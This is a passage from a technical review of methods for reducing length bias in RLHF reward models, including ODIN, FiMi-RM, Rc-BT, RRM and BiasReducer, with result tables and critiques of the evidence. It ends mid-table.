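The apparent success of full retraining is hard to interpret because random scoring would give 50% in the first and last columns. The existing model scored 71.8% on RewardBench's easier chat comparisons and 33.4% on safety before retraining, and 49.1% and 52.9% afterwards. Kim and colleagues call this more balanced, but a model that had lost most of its ability to judge answers would get similar scores. The Chatbot Arena test can't settle this because the shorter answer is better in every pair, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

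### Results for the trained policy

The policies' results are better evidence that the reward models learned something useful. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared its answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. The figures are averages over three runs, with lengths in tokens.

| Policy | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
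| Before PPO | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the existing reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO with the two fully trained models | 36.1% and 37.2% | 30.7% and 32.6% | 1,072 and 1,118 |

(The last row gives both results together because the paper's tables disagree on which reward model produced which.)

The new reward models halved answer length while slightly raising the unadjusted win rate, and all six runs with them beat all three runs with the existing reward model. Random scores would be unlikely to produce this result. ODIN's policy did much worse, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't explain it either, but the comparison may not be fair because the researchers trained that policy with different software and settings.

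The new reward models raised the length-adjusted win rate more than the unadjusted one. With Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 2, the adjusted rate rose from 7.1% with the existing reward model to 12.5% with the new ones, while the unadjusted rate rose from 8.4% to about 9.4%.

### Comparing prompts instead of answers

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep one answer fixed and change the prompt's length instruction. They do this instead of rewriting the training answers, so that the reward model learns when a prompt includes a length requirement.

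One study began by showing that ordinary reward models barely used the prompt. It trained several on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, and then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". The models still chose the same answer in at least 88% of pairs, and the accuracy of one based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56.3% to 60.1%. The answer labelled as better was longer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have done about as well.

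Although the scores depended heavily on length, these models could not apply length instructions. When only one of two answers obeyed a limit such as "150 words or less", they picked that answer about half the time. Adding such instructions to ordinary preference pairs quickly taught the models to check length, but their accuracy at judging quality rose at first and then fell.

The response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT) instead compares two prompts for one answer. Suppose annotators preferred the 18-word answer about bread to the 46-word one:

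- For the chosen answer, the new prompt adds a limit that the answer breaks, such as 10 words. The answer should score higher under the original prompt.
- For the rejected answer, the new prompt adds a limit that the answer meets, such as 60 words. The answer should score higher under the new prompt.

With x₁ for the prompt whose limit the chosen answer breaks and x₂ for the one whose limit the rejected answer meets, the loss is

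−log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x₁, chosen)) − λ · log σ(R(x₂, rejected) − R(x, rejected))

where λ sets the weight of the second kind of pair. The method also includes minimum lengths. Rc-RM is a reward model trained on these pairs together with the original ones.

### Why both chosen and rejected answers need new prompts

Bradley–Terry training normally compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Rc-BT compares scores across prompts, so a constant δ added to every score under a prompt with a length instruction does matter. If the data contained only chosen answers that break the length limit, the score with the instruction should always be the lower one. Setting δ to −3 would then reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.049, even if the model ignored answer length. Rejected answers that satisfy the limit have the opposite effect, because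 their scores should be higher with the instruction. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is lowest at δ = 0 and rises to 1.55 at δ = −3.

When Cai and colleagues trained on only one kind of pair, accuracy on length instructions stayed near 50%, and accuracy on quality fell nearly to that of an ordinary reward model. A model trained only on the pairs with chosen answers gave lower scores to prompts with a length instruction, even when the answer obeyed it.

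Which answer breaks its limit also matters. The first term in the loss raises the chosen answer's score under the original prompt, and the second lowers the rejected answer's. Both changes agree with the annotators' label. But because chosen answers always break their limits and rejected answers always meet them, a reward model that can tell good answers from bad could predict which prompt should score higher without checking the length. Adding chosen answers that meet their limits and rejected answers that break them would remove this shortcut.

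It's less clear why Rc-BT reduces length bias. The same answer appears on both sides of each new pair, so any length bonus that ignores the prompt cancels, and the original pairs keep their imbalance. Cai and colleagues think that an explicit understanding of length replaces the implicit bias. Another possibility is that the new pairs force the reward model to use the prompt, since a model that ignores it gives both sides the same score. That would help the model predict whether an answer fits the question, and make length less useful by comparison.

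Rc-DPO applies the same comparisons to DPO's implicit reward. The normalising terms for the two prompts, Z(x) and Z(x₁), generally differ, so they would not cancel as they do in ordinary DPO. Cai and colleagues therefore modify the RLHF objective and write the policy as a joint probability of prompt and answer. This joint distribution has a single normalising constant, which cancels.

### Results of Rc-RM and Rc-DPO

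To test quality without rewarding length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen answer longer and once with the rejected answer longer, so a model that always picks the longer answer scores 50%. Across six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and Rc-RM 70% to 73%. When the researchers rewrote good answers at three lengths, Rc-RM's scores also changed least.

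The table compares Rc-DPO with standard DPO and with DPO plus the length term of Park and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy to the same model before preference training, followed by the mean response length.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length term | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 33.5%, 517 | 40.4%, 583 | 45.4%, 208 |
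| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 28.4%, 261 | 34.2%, 235 | 44.6%, 228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.3%, 436 | 49.1%, 466 | 58.1%, 202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 42.5%, 248 | 42.6%, 216 | 64.3%, 205 |

Rc-DPO came first in every row and gave the shortest answers. But both Qwen policies won less than half of their comparisons, so unless there were many ties, training made them worse. The same is true of PPO with Rc-RM, where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy won 44.1% with a reward model of its own size and 49.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With ordinary reward models, it won 38.3% and 40.3%, and its answers were more than twice as long. Rc-BT clearly improves on the alternatives in these experiments, but the weak baselines make the gains look more impressive than they are.

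Cai and colleagues report that both methods also improve adherence to length instructions. This is an advantage over methods that try to make a reward model ignore length, since a model that ignores length cannot enforce a user's length limit.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM, the extension of random re-pairing by Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds pairs from existing text by combining a prompt's own answers with answers to other prompts.

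Most of these comparisons are too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept the pairs where the model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. With the 700,000 original pairs, also from RLHFlow, these made up 2.4 million training examples.

The filter probably helps reduce length bias. A biased model is most likely to make mistakes when the off-topic answer is longer, so the filter keeps many such pairs. Consistent with this, about 60% of chosen answers were longer in the original data, but chosen answers were slightly shorter on average in the new data. Pairs with a longer off-topic answer directly penalise an existing length bonus, unlike equal-length pairs. For example, if the relevant answer has 100 tokens and the off-topic one has 300, a bonus of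 0.01 per token reduces the relevant answer's lead by two points.

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models without further training, sampling several answers per prompt and keeping the one the reward model preferred. The table gives length-adjusted and unadjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by mean answer length in characters.

| Answers sampled | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
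| 8 | 36.9%, 50.1%, 3,072 | 47.7%, 53.2%, 1,770 |
| 64 | 40.5%, 57.6%, 2,992 | 62.8%, 63.0%, 1,770 |

Choosing among 64 answers puts more pressure on the reward model than choosing among eight, and RRM's lead was larger with 64. With DPO, RRM shortened answers from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and raised the unadjusted win rate from 41.1% to 43.3%. On RewardBench, most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

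The pairs of two borrowed answers, which RRM labels as ties, contributed little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the overall score on MT-Bench was slightly higher.

Liu and colleagues also introduced a bias deliberately by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then used both reward models to select among sampled answers, some of which began with the phrase. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often. This is good evidence that borrowed answers can weaken a superficial cue, although a fixed phrase is easier to separate from quality than length is.

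### Whether a rewrite changes only length

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones. It uses this division to generate new answers and to label them. Like Kim and colleagues' method, this approach depends on being able to change one set of attributes without changing the other.

Changing only the length is difficult even for a short answer. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the original answer agrees that an album was a singer's fourth and mentions two others, *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams*. One longer version, supposedly with the same content, adds a remark about his "enduring popularity and influence". Another agrees more emphatically and calls his long career fascinating. A third turns the answer into a casual list. The praise, the flattery or the format could change a reward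 model's score, and the method would attribute that change to length.

Shortening a response can remove good content along with length. Suppose A makes five good points and B makes three, and cutting A to B's length removes two of its points. If the reward model scored the original A above B but scores the shortened A below B, it may be responding correctly to the missing points. The method still attributes the flip to length and trains the model to score B above the shortened A.

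Some length-fixed rewrites are no worse than the originals, although the labelling rule always marks them as worse. In the same example, one rewrite names a hit single from each album, which makes it more informative than the original answer.

The rewriting model's style is another cue. GPT-4o-mini's version loses in all length-fixed pairs, which make up about 52% of the training data. It also loses in flipped pairs where the researchers rewrote the answer that first scored higher. If these are half of the flipped pairs, rewrites lose in 76% of the data, and a reward model can lower its training loss by penalising GPT-4o-mini's phrasing. Paraphrasing the other answer in each pair with GPT-4o-mini too would remove most of this cue.

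Rc-BT and RRM avoid these problems in training because neither rewrites answers. Cai and colleagues depend on rewrites for their test of quality, but they used the same test for all their reward models, and the comparisons of trained policies used ordinary prompts and newly generated answers.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), which also warns that existing corrections often go too far, has a narrower goal than making reward independent of length. It requires only that verbosity not make a reward model choose an incorrect answer. For each GSM8K problem, it compares a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The verbose version may differ in tone, detail or style as long as it remains correct. In school mathematics, checking correctness is much easier than checking whether two answers mean the same thing.

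## Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Balancing discards preference pairs, and rewriting answers can change more than their length. Developers can instead keep the original, unbalanced pairs and train the reward model to isolate the part of its score that comes from length. They can then remove that part before training a policy.

### ODIN's two heads

A reward model is usually a language model with one added layer, the head, which turns the model's internal features into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, used two heads on the same features, one for a quality reward r_Q and one for a length reward r_L. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the annotators' choices:

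L_R = −log σ(r_Q(x, chosen) + r_L(x, chosen) − r_Q(x, rejected) − r_L(x, rejected))

This loss does not settle how the score divides between the heads. If the chosen answer leads by 1.5 points, all of the lead could come from r_Q, or 0.3 could come from r_Q and 1.2 from r_L. A second loss determines the split:

L_L = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the token count and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L correlates perfectly with length and r_Q does not correlate with it at all. A third loss, L_O = |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the weights of the two heads towards perpendicular directions. A quality head with zero weights would satisfy both added losses, so the method normalises the weights to rule this out. The total is

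L_R + λ_L · (L_L for chosen answers + L_L for rejected answers) + λ_O · L_O

with both λ set to 1. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q for reinforcement learning. If the 1.5-point lead was 0.3 quality and 1.2 length, it shrinks to 0.3.

Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. The chosen answer was longer in 66% of test pairs.

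| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without L_O | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation disappeared and accuracy fell by less than a point. But the last two columns imply that ODIN's quality head still picks the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators. Most of the ordinary model's excess preference for length, relative to the annotators, therefore remains.

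A likely reason is that ρ is a correlation pooled across prompts. A quality head can lower it by shifting all of a prompt's scores up or down, which leaves any preference for longer answers within that prompt unchanged.

ODIN still improved the trained policies. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at similar lengths. They ran PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network, under many settings and recorded the best result at each mean length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best policies beat those trained with the ordinary reward model, although the ordinary runs had more compute and could also use reward clipping and a length penalty. Eight students then judged policies of matched length and preferred ODIN's in every comparison, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. This human evaluation used only 60 prompts per comparison, but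 matching the lengths makes it more convincing than a plain win rate.

### FiMi-RM's fitted curve

Zero correlation only rules out a linear trend. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 1, 2 and 1, the correlation is zero even though length determines the score exactly. FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore learns the shape of the relation before trying to remove it. It has three stages:

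1. Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and leave its length bias in place.
2. Hold that model fixed and train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The network receives the token count as a list of 32 numbers and outputs a predicted reward r̂. Its loss is −|ρ(r, r̂)|, where r is the reward model's score.
3. Hold r̂ fixed and train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|. This alternates with further fitting every eight steps, so the curve follows the bias as it changes.

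Although both losses use a Pearson correlation, r̂ can be almost any function of length. In the three-answer example, the network could learn the outputs 1, 2 and 1, and the reward model would then receive the maximum penalty.

On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the fitted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or, in some cases, fell slightly. A linear correction works poorly on such a curve. Suppose the bias adds 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, so that equally good answers of 50, 100 and 400 tokens score 1, 2 and 2. Subtracting 0.005 points per token changes these scores to 0.75, 1.5 and 0, which puts the longest answer last.

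The researchers compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a linear length penalty and ODIN. Each cell gives accuracy first on pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, then on pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7%, 56.9% | 80.9%, 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8%, 59.0% | 79.4%, 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6%, 59.5% | 76.8%, 56.7% |
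| FiMi-RM | 73.6%, 65.7% | 69.1%, 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, ranging from 69.8% to 70.5% with Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.8% with Gemma. Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. By the same calculation as before, FiMi-RM comes closest to that rate, picking the longer answer in about 57% of pairs with Qwen and 54% with Gemma. ODIN picks it in about 63% with both, and the ordinary models in about 65% with Qwen and 69% with Gemma.

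The next table shows the results of using these reward models for best-of-eight selection and for DPO. In best-of-eight selection, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers. For DPO, it relabels 8,000 existing preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those from the same language model before preference training. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate, the unadjusted win rate and the mean length in tokens.

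| Reward model | Best of eight, Qwen | Best of eight, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3%, 73.8%, 148 | 62.9%, 65.8%, 179 | 58.6%, 61.7%, 254 | 57.4%, 59.8%, 267 |
| Length penalty | 69.2%, 74.5%, 144 | 62.7%, 65.6%, 158 | 57.7%, 62.9%, 227 | 57.8%, 60.0%, 250 |
| ODIN | 71.4%, 75.6%, 115 | 63.5%, 65.2%, 168 | 58.9%, 63.2%, 244 | 58.0%, 61.2%, 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 76.4%, 125 | 66.7%, 67.8%, 123 | 62.2%, 67.3%, 174 | 59.5%, 61.6%, 189 |

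FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in every comparison, with answers 16% to 31% shorter than the ordinary model's. The unadjusted win rates are more persuasive, because a judge that favours length should have penalised the shorter answers. Some leads over ODIN are only about a point and could easily be noise.

The results also don't show that the curve caused the improvement. ODIN differs from FiMi-RM in its linear measure of length, but also in its two heads and training schedule. Running FiMi-RM with a straight line in place of the network would be a cleaner test.

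### How decorrelation can remove quality

The fitted curve gives the reward that a model typically assigns at each length, so it includes any extra reward that longer answers get because they are better. The table shows four answers to one prompt, scored by a perfect reward model whose scores equal their true quality. The third column gives the straight line that best fits the scores against length.

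| Tokens | Quality and original score | Fitted trend | Score after removing the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.1 | +0.9 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| 400 | 4 | 3.7 | +0.3 |

The original scores had a correlation of 0.8 with length only because the better answers tended to be longer, not because of length bias. The correction reduces that correlation to zero, but it also ranks the second-best answer above the best and the worst above the third-best. The correlation between score and quality falls from 1 to 0.6.

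If quality has a correlation of c with length, removing the linear trend with length from a perfect quality score leaves a score whose correlation with quality is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.3 this is 0.95, so the loss is small. It becomes serious only when length and quality are strongly correlated, as they might be for requests for detailed explanations.

Now suppose the reward model has a length bias that adds 0.01 points per token to every score. The fitted trend gets steeper by the same amount, and the corrected scores are again −0.3, +0.9, −0.9 and +0.3. Scores and lengths alone therefore can't show whether a correction is removing bias or quality. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as the content of the answers or how people judge the same content at different lengths.

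ODIN and FiMi-RM do less damage than this example suggests, because the Bradley–Terry loss penalises them for ranking a pair against the annotators' choice. Training therefore balances removing the length trend against matching those choices, rather than simply subtracting the trend. But if the annotators have a length bias, matching their choices also pulls the reward towards length.

### Other ways to isolate the effect of length

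*Loose lips sink ships* uses a product of experts, which multiplies the outputs of a large main reward model and a small "bias-only" one and trains both on the same preferences. The small model has a higher learning rate and receives text with random noise added, so it should learn crude cues such as length, while the main model should learn the rest. The method doesn't measure length during training. After training, the developer discards the small model.

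With reward models built on the BLOOMZ language model, this lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.39 to 0.30. PPO with the method made another policy's answers 15% shorter than PPO with an ordinary reward model did, and human judges gave them a win rate of 57%, counting ties as half. However, the method separated length from quality poorly. Across four model sizes, the bias-only model's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main model's, and it reached 66.7% at the largest size. Always choosing the longer answer would be right in about 58% of pairs on a similar test set, so the bias-only model, which is discarded, had probably learned something about quality.

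Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the reward model's scores without changing the model. They treat each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias at each length with a regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length, then subtract it from the score. The method needs no training and can fit a nonlinear relationship between length and bias, but it is directly exposed to the problem in the four-answer example because no preference loss counteracts the correction.

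*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this calibration with its own method on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs and the plainer style in "Hard" ones. For the reward model FsfairX, calibration raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% and lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving overall accuracy at 71.3%. Accuracy would be about equal on both sets if style had no effect, so the reversed gap shows that calibration replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Using the calibrated scores to build DPO data for a Gemma model raised the length-adjusted win rate from 55.3% to 60.6% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 58.6% to 51.3%.

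Another approach compares whole distributions of rewards instead of correlations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into length bins and add a penalty for every pair of bins whose rewards are distributed differently. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that grows as two distributions move apart. The penalty can therefore apply when the spreads differ, even if the averages match. They acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a reward that ignores length.

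Their "conditional" variant applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Suppose annotators chose 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones, and a reward model gives chosen answers 1 and rejected answers 0. Long answers then average 0.7 and short ones 0.3. The unconditional penalty would push these averages together, whereas the conditional one would be zero. The conditional variant preserves differences in quality, but it also preserves any part of the 70% that came from the annotators' own bias. So does ODIN's length loss, which also treats chosen and rejected answers separately. In experiments with Llama 3 8B and PPO, both variants gave a better trade-off between win rate and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

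ALBM, from Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, starts with ODIN's two heads but keeps the length head. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

R(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x) · r_L(x, y)

If r_L scores a longer answer 2 points higher than a shorter one, a weight p(x) of 0.5 adds 1 point to the longer answer's lead, and a weight of zero adds nothing. The weight depends on the prompt because a request to explain something simply may deserve a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic taste hot. But the weight comes from the same annotators' choices, so if they overvalue padding on open-ended questions, ALBM can learn to reward it there.

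BiasReducer, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, changes only the final layer of an existing reward model. If the score is w · h, where h is the vector of internal features and w the weights of the head, the method finds a direction C in which the features vary with length and weakens w along it:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C

With w = (2, 1) and C = (1, 0), setting λ = 1 gives (0, 1), which removes the dependence on that direction, and λ = 0.5 gives (1, 1), which halves it. The method finds C from natural differences in length and from rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. It then picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a set amount. Other edits target traits such as confidence and flattery, and the method selects which edits to apply to each new dataset without using any preference labels.

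Combining several edits raised mean accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of style conflicts from Chatbot Arena. These pairs test cases where style misleads the model, so they don't measure how much accuracy the edits lose when the better answer is also longer. The policy results are more reassuring. GRPO with the original reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 words to 331. With the edited reward model, answers averaged 285 words, and an AI judge rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29.

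### Comparison with length-controlled pairs

The clearest advantage of separating length inside the model is that it doesn't require discarding training pairs. Balancing the data by length discards at least 32% of pairs if the longer answer wins as often as in ODIN's test set, and at least 16% if it wins as often as in FiMi-RM's.

| Method | Preference data | Assumed form of the bias | Legitimate effects of length |
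|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced pairs | Discards some pairs | None beyond the width of the bins | Partly lost |
| ODIN | Keeps all pairs | Linear | Partly lost |
| FiMi-RM | Keeps all pairs | Any curve, the same for every prompt | Partly lost |
| Product of experts | Keeps all pairs | Whatever a small model learns from noisy text | Lost if the small model learns them |
| Huang and colleagues' calibration | Needs only scored answers | A locally linear trend | Lost if they follow the trend |
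| Causal regularisation | Keeps all pairs | None beyond the width of the bins | Better protected in the conditional variant |
| ALBM | Keeps all pairs | A length reward scaled for each prompt | Kept where annotators rewarded length |
| BiasReducer | Needs existing pairs and rewrites, but no retraining | One direction in the model's features | Protected by a limit on lost accuracy |

Balancing makes few assumptions about the shape of the bias, but like the other methods it can remove some of the quality signal along with the length bias. Pairs made by rewriting a response at a different length could avoid this, provided the rewrite preserves the content.

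Bu and colleagues directly compared balancing with two of the alternatives, using Vicuna-7B and the WebGPT comparisons. The last column shows each policy's win and loss rates against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4o. The remaining judgements were ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Mean length after PPO | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
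| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 tokens | – |
| Length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 tokens | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 tokens | 28%, 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 tokens | 37%, 28% |

Balancing and ODIN produced reward models with similar accuracy and similar correlations, but very different policies. Answers averaged 198 tokens before PPO. ODIN kept that length nearly constant, while balancing cut it by more than a third. ALBM was the only method to win more comparisons than it lost. Its answers were also the longest of the three, so the judge's preference for longer answers may account for part of its lead.

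Bu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of balancing and ODIN to errors on "length-sensitive" pairs. The error rate on these pairs was 19% for the ordinary model, 44% for balancing, 45% for ODIN and 30% for ALBM. However, they sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by what the prompt asked for, so the extra errors may simply result from losing the preference for longer answers.

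## Reward models that came to penalise long answers

A reward model can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* found that four recent reward models were worse at telling correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones when the correct solution was wordy. It describes this as overcorrection, which implies that developers tried to remove a preference for long answers and went too far.

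Three of the four models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and are based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the study included a 2023 reward model from OpenAssistant, based on DeBERTa, an older language model.

### What the developers did about length

*One Bias After Another* attributes the penalty on long answers to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for verbose ones. It cites the papers that introduced the models, but the curation those papers describe in their main text does not select pairs by length.

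Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reduced 40 million public preference pairs to 26 million for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Annotators checked a small part of the data, using a search engine for factual claims and having a language model run any code. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. For the remaining data, the researchers compared each pair's existing label with the scores of reward models trained on the checked pairs, and language models settled many of the disagreements. These steps check whether the better answer is labelled "chosen". The researchers also removed malformed pairs, duplicates and pairs that overlapped with test prompts. They trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which has no length term.

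Liu and colleagues claim that their data made the models less sensitive to style, citing results on RM-Bench. The Llama-based model scored 97.0% on the benchmark's Easy pairs and 86.5% on its Hard ones, in which the better answer is the plainer one. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% and 42.1%. The improvement is large, but the remaining gap still reflects a bias towards elaborate answers. The gap is larger for the two Qwen-based models. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.9% and 70.1%, and the smallest scored 90.3% and 54.8%.

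The AllenAI model was a by-product of work on a benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a range of reward models to see how the base model, training settings and data affected scores. They trained on two existing preference mixes, Tulu and Skywork, separately and together, and they too used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Careful labelling may still have indirectly weakened a preference for length, since annotators who have to verify each claim are less likely to be impressed by padding, though this is different from balancing or filtering pairs by length.

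### A test with padded solutions

To build the test, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, then took one correct and one wrong solution. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times its length, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

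A reward model passes the test if it picks the correct solution over the wrong one equally often in both versions. A model that passes may still favour brevity: if it gives the concise correct solution 3 points, the verbose correct one 2.5 and the wrong one 1, it picks the correct solution in both versions.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
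| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards long answers. It does no better than chance on solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions must come from their length or something correlated with it.

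All four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. The AllenAI model then prefers the wrong solution on 44% of problems, up from 19%. But even this model prefers the verbose correct solution to the concise wrong one on most problems.

Lower accuracy also doesn't prove that a model penalises length. Suppose the score gap between correct and wrong solutions is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. The correct solution then scores higher 84% of the time. If verbosity lowers the correct solution's score by half a point, that falls to 69%. It also falls to 69% if verbosity leaves the average gap unchanged but doubles the standard deviation, perhaps because errors are harder to spot in a long text. These figures are close to those of the larger Qwen-based model, so its accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

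The rewriting may also partly explain the lower scores. The researchers checked whether the original solutions were correct, but they do not describe checking the verbose versions. If rewriting introduced mistakes into a solution, a good reward model should have given it a lower score.

### Whether length curation caused the penalty

No experiment in *One Bias After Another* isolates the cause. Doing so would require training the same base model on the same preference data with and without length control, then giving both the test. The DeBERTa model is a poor substitute for the version without length control, because it differs from the other models in age, architecture and training data.

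Among the newer models, the three Skywork models share a training pipeline but lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points of accuracy, so the base model seems to matter. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that the base model mattered far more than the choice of preference data for accuracy on mathematics. The two Llama-based models share a base model but lost 7.5 and 25.0 points, so training matters too, though this comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

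Another possible cause is the mathematics in the training data. Wrong solutions tend to be longer than correct ones, as the figures for DeepSeek-V3-Base showed. If developers label mathematics pairs by correctness, a reward model can learn that long solutions are more likely to be wrong and penalise them, even if nobody tried to control length. This would also explain how the same model could favour longer answers to other kinds of prompt. Researchers could test this by training one reward model with the mathematics pairs and another without them.

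If this is the cause, "overcorrection" is the wrong word, and relaxing a length control would not help because there was none.

### Removing a verbosity direction

The proposed repair needs no retraining. It edits h, the vector of internal activations that the head turns into a score, which comes from the last layer at the answer's final token. There are three steps:

1. Compute the mean of h over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise correct ones.
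2. Subtract the concise mean from the verbose mean and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p along which verbose and concise solutions differ.
3. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p before computing the score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the head is linear, with a score of w · h, the corrected score is

w · h′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

If w · p is negative, the model penalises verbosity along this direction, and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers relative to concise ones. It lowers them if w · p is positive. The same procedure can therefore correct both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones.

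For example, let p = (1, 0) and w = (−0.5, 1), so that the first number in each vector measures verbosity and the second correctness:

| Solution | h | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Wrong | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Verbose, correct | (5, 3) | 0.5 | 3 |

Before the correction, the wrong solution beats the verbose correct one. Afterwards, both correct solutions beat it.

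With a linear head, this is equivalent to BiasReducer's full-strength edit of the final layer, because removing p from the activations gives the same score as removing it from the weights. The methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove.

Fitting a trend to scores and lengths can remove differences in quality when the longer answers are better. Comparing two versions of the same solution avoids this problem. Both versions here should be equally correct, so correctness should largely cancel from p. However, p will still include the effects of anything else the rewriting changes, including tone, additional explanation and the rewriting model's style.

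After the repair, the verbose solutions did better in all four newer models:

| Reward model | Accuracy after repair, concise | Accuracy after repair, verbose | Difference before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +34.2 to +0.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −7.5 to −5.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −11.8 to −3.0 |
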